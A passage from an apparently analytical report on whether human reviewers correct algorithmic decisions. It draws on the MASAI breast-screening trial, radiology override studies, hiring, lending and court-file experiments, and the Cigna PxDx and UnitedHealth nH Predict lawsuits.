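| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening, almost the same number of false positives, and 44% fewer readings.

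The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some are tumours that the radiologists overlooked, and others grew later. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading increased the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, but did not establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless carried the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the 12% difference nonsignificant.

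The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 11 fewer with AI, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Without AI, most of those 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and a few might never have done harm. Reassuringly, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade type most likely to lead to needless treatment. But the published results do not show whether finding the extra cancers earlier saved lives.

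Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved, rather than measuring it, by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Seventy-two seconds was too little time for the adjusters in the insurance example, but most of these radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so a short review can still be a careful one.

The AI also routed mammograms well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. At scores from 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for every cancer they found. These counts exclude any tumour that received a low score and was then missed by the single radiologist.

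### What the radiologists' review added

MASAI compared two complete screening procedures. It had no group in which AI decided alone or in which a single radiologist worked without AI. It therefore cannot show how well the software would have performed alone, how many of its errors the radiologists corrected, or whether the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk cases.

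In the first part of the trial, the software flagged 490 women with the very highest scores. Radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of them but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues and Hernström and colleagues both take such figures as support for giving radiologists the final decision.

The radiologists spared many women further tests by not recalling everyone the software flagged. Automatically recalling them all would have added 301 recalls in a group that had 617 false positives, so it could have raised false alarms by almost half. But the software's strongest warnings were about as reliable as an ordinary recall. At least 28% of the 490 flagged women had cancer, compared with 25% of the women whom two radiologists recalled without AI.

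Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did examine AI without a radiologist's initial reading. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests that adding a radiologist's reading to AI increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, though the estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be small. Even with AI alone, radiologists met to discuss flagged mammograms before recalling anyone.

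MASAI tested one AI system at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from screening programmes elsewhere. In Denmark, the detection rate was 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without it. In Germany, it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither the Danish nor the German study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

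### Why a 2% override rate is hard to interpret

Advocates of human review often rely on much weaker evidence than MASAI. The World Economic Forum article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. It uses this to argue that companies should invest in experienced people who can overrule a model.

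The study, from the New York hospital network Northwell Health, was published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 32,501 CT scans of patients who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The AI flagged suspected clots so that radiologists could prioritise those scans. According to the respiratory-care magazine RT, the AI's results matched the radiologists' readings on 97.8% of scans. Specialists then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The AI alone would have missed 483 clots, or 15% of the total.

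Only about a tenth of the scans showed a clot, so the software could miss about one clot in seven and still have an override rate of 2%. A program that always output "no clot" would have matched the radiologists' readings on roughly 90% of the scans.

The figure of nearly nine in ten is less certain than it appears. Carey (2024) reported in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* that the radiologists' share was 77% when the team presented the study at a conference. The radiologists had also seen the AI's result, so the study could not fully measure how much this influenced them. The specialists examined only cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so they could not find clots that both had missed.

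Suppose two hospitals each process 10,000 scans, and in both, radiologists override the AI 200 times and are right 180 times. The first hospital's AI made 200 errors, so its radiologists caught 90% of them. The second hospital's AI made 900, so its radiologists caught only 20% and missed the other 720, which are among the 9,800 scans where they agreed with the AI. Both hospitals could report a 2% override rate and say that nine in ten overrides were right. To discover the difference, they would have to re-read a random sample of the scans where the radiologists and the AI agreed, or follow up the patients.

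*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found the same ambiguity in a hospital system where nearly 400 radiologists interpreted over 100,000 such scans before and after AI was introduced. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or developed automation bias. Hospitals' wish to avoid missed diagnoses and liability may also have pushed radiologists to agree with the AI.

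The data also recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's key image, a rough sign of whether they had looked at its evidence. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both accepted 81% of the AI's positive results, so an override rate cannot distinguish the two groups. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was checking it carefully.

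A better test is to score the software, the experts and the two together against the same independently established answers. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* did this at three hospitals. The AI made 43 errors, radiologists made 29, and radiologists using the AI made 7. But experts are not always better than the software they review. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which covered 3,316 patients, radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. If those radiologists had often overruled the AI, they might well have made the results worse.

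### The conditions that made review work

MASAI's radiologists had a lot of practice at one narrow task. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and nobody with two years or less could read alone in the AI group. Many companies can hire people with the right licence, but a licence doesn't guarantee that kind of practice. An insurance adjuster may know the policies well but have seldom seen the kinds of mistake the software makes.

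The radiologists could also check the AI against independent evidence, because they had the mammogram itself. The adjuster in the water-damage case can do the same if the photographs and invoice are on the screen. An employee who reviews an account closure may see only a risk score and a short list of transactions, and can do little except decide whether to trust the score. A loan officer has a harder problem, because no document in the file shows whether the applicant will repay.

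Many of the mistakes in MASAI came to light later. Biopsies and surgery showed which recalls had been right, and interval cancers revealed some of the tumours that screening had missed. Companies often lack this feedback, especially for refusals. A lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An insurer may hear nothing from a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal, and will then count the decision as a success. It could find some of these mistakes by having someone reinvestigate a random sample of refusals from scratch.

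Routing by risk is the easiest part of MASAI to imitate, but it depends on the same feedback. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for the cancers. A company that doesn't know which of its past decisions were wrong can still sort cases by score but has no good way to check whether the high-scoring ones contain most of the errors.

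The die may also have helped because it assigned each radiologist to read without AI in about half of the sessions, so they kept practising the unaided skill needed to review a machine's output. They would lose that practice in routine use, with AI on every image, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much. An insurer that hides the software's proposal in some claims to measure its influence on adjusters would also keep them in practice.

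## Hiring, lending and court files: experiments on whether reviewers correct the machine

Hiring managers and loan officers rarely have evidence as direct as the mammograms in the MASAI trial. In the main experiments on decisions like theirs, reviewers did little to correct the software's mistakes. The best results came from a study of court files, in which the software pointed reviewers to the passages its answers were based on.

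### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment on whether reviewers stop software from discriminating. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public, who had five minutes to add up as many rows of four numbers as they could. They also decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and they could keep everything. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used each applicant's age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men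 strongly and Germans somewhat.

Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the discriminatory one. Human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more. The researchers told everyone who had AI whether it took gender and nationality into account. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic.

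Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory version as often as the fair one. As a result, AI hardly improved their choices. Human-resources staff hired people who solved about 59 sums on average without AI and 60 with either version. Following every recommendation would have raised the average to 61 with the fair version and 65 with the discriminatory one, although these two figures may be too high because the researchers had trained the software on the same applicants.

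The advice had only a weak influence, but it changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The discriminatory AI moved their choices towards men and further towards Germans. The published accounts disagree about how far choices shifted towards men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that a bias against men turned into a bias against women. In the longer report's detailed results, the bias against men shrank overall and reversed only among male professionals.

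The fair version removed the gender gap but did not reduce German professionals' preference for German applicants. Before choosing, the professionals had rated how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. These stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, meaning that they rejected useful advice, rather than automation bias, which fits the 55% figure. But this is a very bad result for a company that relies on reviewers to block discrimination, because the professionals ignored most of what was useful in the advice and still took on some of its bias.

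The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also believed they were better than AI at judging applicants case by case, although professionals working without AI had done no better than random selection.

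### Large errors that looked reasonable

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that reviewers were worst at dealing with the errors that mattered most. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how real American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student they saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the advice, while the other 184 could change it.

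Participants who could change the model's advice were less likely to do so when its error was large than when it was small. When they did change it, they made smaller changes to the worse recommendations. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, yet they felt more confident than the group that had to accept the advice (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale). Being able to adjust the advice also made people more willing to use the model. They chose it 73% of the time, compared with 66% when they had to accept its answer.

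Participants followed the model's advice more closely than a person's, which is a sign of automation bias. But they also neglected the largest errors in advice from people, so deference to machines can't be the whole explanation. The task probably contributed, because the model makes its largest errors on students whose results don't match their profiles, such as one with every apparent disadvantage who scores near the top. Participants had only the profile, so the worst recommendations may have looked sensible.

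### How automation bias works

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a machine's answer can distort a reviewer's judgement. People may use the answer as a shortcut and stop looking for other information. They may also anchor on it, treating it as a starting point and adjusting too little from there.

Common workflows encourage both. The system displays its assessment, and the official presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, without having to form a separate view. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi this way to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, and the system doesn't show officials that figure. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove automation bias, because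 the inmates rated high-risk may still be more likely to reoffend than the rest. But officials who don't know how often the system is wrong have little basis for deciding when to doubt it.

In the first of two experiments, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Across the experiments, people were more accurate when they gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's wrong answer.

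That conflicts with the heart-sound experiment described earlier, in which forming a view first did not help physicians resist the AI's errors, possibly because the witness statements were clear enough for most people to reach the right verdict by themselves. Faint heart sounds are harder to classify, and a wrong first impression gives little protection against wrong advice. An insurer might therefore ask adjusters to judge first when the documents usually make the answer clear, and send ambiguous cases to a second expert.

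### Court files with the evidence attached

These results are consistent with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do worse in decision tasks and when the AI alone outperformed the person, and better when the person alone outperformed the AI. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they tested older software, and many gave people a recommendation without an easy way to check it.

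*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested software designed to help reviewers check default judgments, which a court can issue against defendants who do not respond to a lawsuit. In debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so a court employee may be the only person who looks for mistakes in the creditor's claim. The court's staff attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements.

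The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The court rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled without regard to outcome, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

The assistant uses a language model to find quotes and tables in the file that bear on each requirement. It confirms that each passage appears in the file before recommending "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

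Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6%, and needed about 26% less time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
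|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is documented and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30% |
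| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy, and the last two compare students who used the assistant with students who worked alone. The reductions in errors were statistically significant only in the first three rows. The time savings were significant for every requirement except the chain of ownership and the debtor's agreement, and ranged from 24% to 34%.

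The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases, people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. In this study, students with the assistant did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements. Their lead over the assistant was only one to three points and could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that the usual loss can be avoided than that the students added much.

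The drop in errors also came mostly from fewer false alarms. For the written-off balance, the study's figures imply that unaided students wrongly failed about 26 files and missed 3 of the 14 real defects, while students with the assistant wrongly failed about 9 and missed 2. Across the three requirements with significant reductions, wrongly failed files fell from about 93 to 41, but missed defects fell only from 12 to 10.

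The assistant reduced errors least when students checked whether the request matched the complaint. They caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant, compared with 11 without it, but they also wrongly failed about five more files, so overall accuracy barely changed. Even so, the assistant may have benefited debtors most on this requirement, because these were the defects that should have reduced what debtors had to pay.

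This makes it hard to predict how much the assistant would help the court. A court that rejects almost nothing has few false alarms to remove, so most of the benefit would have to come from catching defects. Defects were too rare in the experiment to measure that benefit well.

### Whether explanations improve oversight

The Joint Research Centre's professionals followed the software equally often, and rated it equally fair, whether or not it discriminated. They did so despite having a detailed explanation, since the screen showed a grade for each characteristic and they had read in the instructions whether the software discriminated. Sellers often present explanations as the way to make human review work. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so a company would learn little by asking its reviewers how much the software influences them.

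The explanations also misled some participants about how the software worked. Gaudeul and colleagues used LIME, a common method that approximates a complicated model with a simple weight for each characteristic. In interviews, participants criticised the software for considering characteristics one at a time, although the underlying model could combine them. Some also valued the explanations for reassuring them about a decision they had already made, which largely defeats the purpose of oversight.

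Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. They also note that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A citation is still useful in that case, because the reviewer can check the claim against the document. They describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with AI summaries or AI highlighting of legal complaints. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

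The default-judgment study had no group that saw the recommendations without the citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations and how much from advice that was better than the students' own judgement. The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, which suggests that many of them were checking, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

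Citations help less when the problem is in how several documents fit together. A reviewer checking the chain of ownership has to follow the debt from one buyer to the next, and students caught only three of the six defects whether or not they had the assistant. In the water-damage case, a link to the invoice line about the burst joint would help the adjuster far more than a paragraph on why the software flagged a possible slow leak. Citations would not help if the software missed the invoice and cited only the photographs.

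### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Software that is accurate on average can also mislead reviewers, because two equally good models often score the same person differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affected how admissions officers at a selective American university judged applicants.

The researchers built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Both scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applications. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher one.

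The difference was 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an effect much above one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even a one-point effect would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence.

The study also doesn't show that the officers were correcting errors. They may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated small differences as unimportant, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish the two. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus. A system that recommends "reject" and asks for confirmation might have influenced them much more.

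Studies of other public decisions show that experts can help or harm when they override a machine. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, judges' departures from recommended bail decisions were harsher for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review such research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override it, and there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions.

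### Evidence, incentives and rare errors

These results probably differ largely because some reviewers had evidence that could expose a mistake and others didn't. The law students had the whole case file, and hotline staff hear from the caller. The hiring and lending professionals saw the same few characteristics the software used, and Sele and Chugunova's participants saw only the profile. They could disagree with the software but had no good way to find out whether it was wrong.

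Paying for accuracy did not make up for this. Sele and Chugunova's participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for a good prediction, and the hiring and lending professionals also earned more for better choices. The law students received a fixed $100 gift card and did much better. Incentives can also work against the review's purpose. The discriminatory software in the Joint Research Centre's experiment picked the more profitable applicants, so a professional who resisted it stood to lose money. A bank that pays loan officers by profit and expects them to prevent discrimination creates the same conflict. None of these experiments varied the pay, so they can't show how much reviewers who have the evidence would improve with better incentives.

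These studies also did not vary how often the software was wrong. The AI in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment erred in one case out of three, while the court assistant was wrong about the written-off balance in only 6% of files. As with the CT scans, a careless reviewer can score well when errors are rare. Six of the 92 randomly sampled court requests had the most serious kind of defect, so the court, which approved all 92, was right about 93% of the time. Seeding the files with known errors would show whether reviewers were catching mistakes or just approving everything.

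### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these participants were not doing their real jobs. The Joint Research Centre recruited working professionals but had them choose strangers to add up numbers or repay a few euros. It also excluded nearly 1,000 people who failed questions about the instructions, so the remaining sample may have been unusually attentive. Sele and Chugunova's participants were 24 years old on average, and none had to answer to an employer or an angry applicant.

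The size of the effects also varies a lot with the setting. The hiring and lending professionals chose the software's clear favourite only 55% of the time, while Catalan prison officials agree with RisCanvi 97% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American hiring experiment in which participants reproduced the racial bias of a simulated AI. These figures measure different things, but a company can't assume that its own staff will follow software as often as the participants in one experiment did.

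The law students differed from court staff in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They were new to the work, but had a checklist that the court does not normally use and more than twice as much time per case. Experienced staff might catch more mistakes, or might stop opening the cited pages after months in which the assistant was nearly always right. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court to examine these long-term effects.

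## Two US health insurers: physicians signing off denials proposed by software

Policyholders have sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and Cigna, one of the largest, claiming that software made decisions the insurers had said clinicians would make. Both companies say doctors made the denials. Cigna's doctors allegedly denied claims in batches without opening patients' files, whereas the law students in the Los Angeles study had the whole case file and up to ten minutes for each case.

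Judges have let parts of both lawsuits go ahead, but court filings up to September 2026 show no judgment on the merits in either. The parties therefore still dispute what the insurers' doctors did.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A bill from a doctor or laboratory carries one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify certain tests and treatments, and PxDx checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the list for the procedure billed. If it isn't, the system groups the claim with others to be denied as not medically necessary. A medical director, a licensed doctor who works for the insurer, then signs off on the denials as a group.

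Suppose a patient with bone pain has a vitamin D test, and her doctor bills it under the code for a routine check-up. The test looks unnecessary from the codes alone, although one line in her notes would explain it. A medical director who read the notes could approve the claim, but one who saw only the codes would have no more information than the software had. That director would be in the same position as the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

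The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes a claim, the time allowed in the earlier insurance example, the same work would have taken roughly 90 doctors working full time for the two months (30,000 hours).

The 1.2-second average could come from a doctor spending one minute on a batch of 50 claims, without looking at each one for 1.2 seconds. The doctor may have read none of them, or may have checked that the same rule applied to all 50. Checking the rule once could be sensible if every claim in the batch has the same mismatch, but the doctor has then reviewed the rule rather than each patient's case. Meta's staff similarly wrote rules for product reviews and left software to apply them.

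Cigna disputes this account, describing PxDx as a simple sorting technology, not AI, that it has used for more than a decade to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures. The check happens after treatment, so Cigna says it never denies anyone care, and a doctor whose claim fails can correct the codes or appeal. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), a case page for a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut, records that Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" news article.

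The point about timing is fair, and it makes PxDx less dangerous than a system that stops treatment, but patients can still be left with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly matters for the lawsuits, because a doctor who signs a denial without looking at it adds just as little whether a lookup table or a neural network proposed it.

### Why pushing a button did not count as a doctor's decision

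Six policyholders brought the version of the California complaint that Judge Dale Drozd considered in March 2025. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) decided whether the case could continue. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

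The complaint alleged that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had kept this promise. It argued that doctors had made the decisions, since the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches.

Drozd rejected that argument. Many of these plans come under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires the companies that run them to follow the plans' terms. Courts sometimes defer to a company's reading of those terms, and Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that he owed Cigna the most deference the law allows. He still found that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

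He reached the same conclusion under a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. If the 1.2-second figure was right, he wrote, the doctors could not "even provide oversight for the algorithm". European judges made a similar distinction between real and symbolic review after Uber deactivated drivers' accounts.

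Drozd did not say how long a review has to take, so a company can't conclude from his ruling that ten seconds or two minutes would be enough. Even a long review might well fail if the reviewer's screen shows only codes.

Most of the plaintiffs' claims nevertheless failed, at least in the form they had then.

| Plaintiffs | Payment of the denied benefits | Breach of duty under ERISA | California unfair competition law |
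|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed | Allowed to proceed |

Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for example, quoted a Cigna policy that calls her type of ultrasound medically necessary for some patients, but Drozd pointed out that the policy was a guideline for handling claims, not the insurance plan. He let the plaintiffs amend every claim he dismissed.

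The surviving legal claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the plaintiffs could win them even if a careful doctor would have denied every insurance claim. The ruling confirms that an injunction could require Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims, but it leaves open how much money, if any, the plaintiffs could recover for the breach of duty.

### Cigna's letters as evidence

Drozd found from Cigna's records that PxDx had not reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow, which removed them from the dispute over PxDx. Dr Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated under oath that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that no such letter existed for these three. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often conceals its use of the system, but they offered no evidence.

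Randall Rentsch, by contrast, had received a letter in 2016 stating that PxDx had reviewed one of his insurance claims. The letter helped connect him to the system, but it also meant he could have discovered the practice years before he sued, so his claim under California law came too late. His ERISA claim survived because its time limit depends on what he actually knew, and he said he had learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article.

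A checkpoint's records can therefore help a company even if the checkpoint itself is weak. Cigna's letters were enough to narrow the case because they showed which claims had gone through the system, although they were not evidence that the company's doctors had read anything.

By August 2026 only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they and Cigna reported that the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses were testifying once for both the California and Connecticut cases. The plaintiffs want to represent other policyholders in a class action, which needs the judge's approval. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) gave 15 October as the deadline for requesting that approval. The two sides asked to move it to 29 October,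 with Cigna's reply due in January 2027 and all other motions by 17 May. The existing schedule put the trial at the end of November 2027.

### What nH Predict does at UnitedHealth

The UnitedHealth case concerns patients in Medicare Advantage plans who still needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth uses naviHealth, which one of its subsidiaries bought in 2020, to manage patients' care after they leave hospital.

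Its software, nH Predict, uses records of similar past patients to estimate how a new patient will progress, including how long they will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and where they will probably go afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how staff use these estimates.

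About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stays. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the case individually. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians deny coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict when they do.

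On paper this is a better checkpoint than Cigna's. Every refusal goes to a doctor, who is supposed to have the patient's clinical information. The doctor also has a specific question to answer, because Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. The doctor cannot answer that question from an estimate of how long similar patients stayed.

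But the software can influence a denial even if it plays no part in the decision itself. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The coordinator then either extends coverage or refers the case to a doctor. If each review had a 3% chance of ending in a wrongful denial, a patient reviewed three times would face a risk of almost 9%. By affecting the number of reviews, the prediction would affect the patient's risk even if the doctor never saw it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators remain responsible for the dates and set them using clinical judgement.

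The plaintiffs allege much more direct influence, claiming that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions, even when patients needed more care. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* (Hilton, 2026) summarises an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. If that target applied to individual patients, it would allow a difference of less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days.

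Such a target would leave the coordinators' formal powers intact but discourage their use. A nurse could still approve another week for a patient who was recovering slowly, but would miss the target by doing so. Referring the patient to a doctor on the predicted day would be safer for the nurse, so the doctor would receive cases that the software had in effect selected.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all of this. It admits some facts about Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, but these do not show who or what made the decision to deny coverage. Lokken was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle and was receiving physical therapy in early July. Appeals on his behalf followed the denial, and UnitedHealth did not cover the services he received after the denial.

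### The 90% figure and the Senate's denial rates

The most quoted number in the case is the 90% error rate that the complaint attributes to nH Predict. The plaintiffs base it on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a federal judge reversed, and they say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would prove 180 errors but would be weak evidence about the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

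The figure is also not an error rate for the software. If UnitedHealth's account is right, a physician made each of those denials, so the reversals would count against both the physicians and the review checkpoint. A company should investigate why nine in ten of its reviewed denials are reversed when patients appeal.

Better data come from *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests to authorise post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019, the year naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans.

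The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. They also cover requests for advance authorisation, whereas the dispute over nH Predict mostly concerns patients already in a facility. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on the tool to deny advance requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of those reviews in May 2023. The increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and procedures more generally. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new process only helped patients plan their recovery. Congress has continued to ask questions. Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines* (2026) reports that two senators demanded records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers about their use of AI and advance authorisation to deny such care.

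### The promise that kept the case alive

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven original claims in February 2025. The Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, so it blocked claims that would have required the court to decide whether patients deserved more care or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

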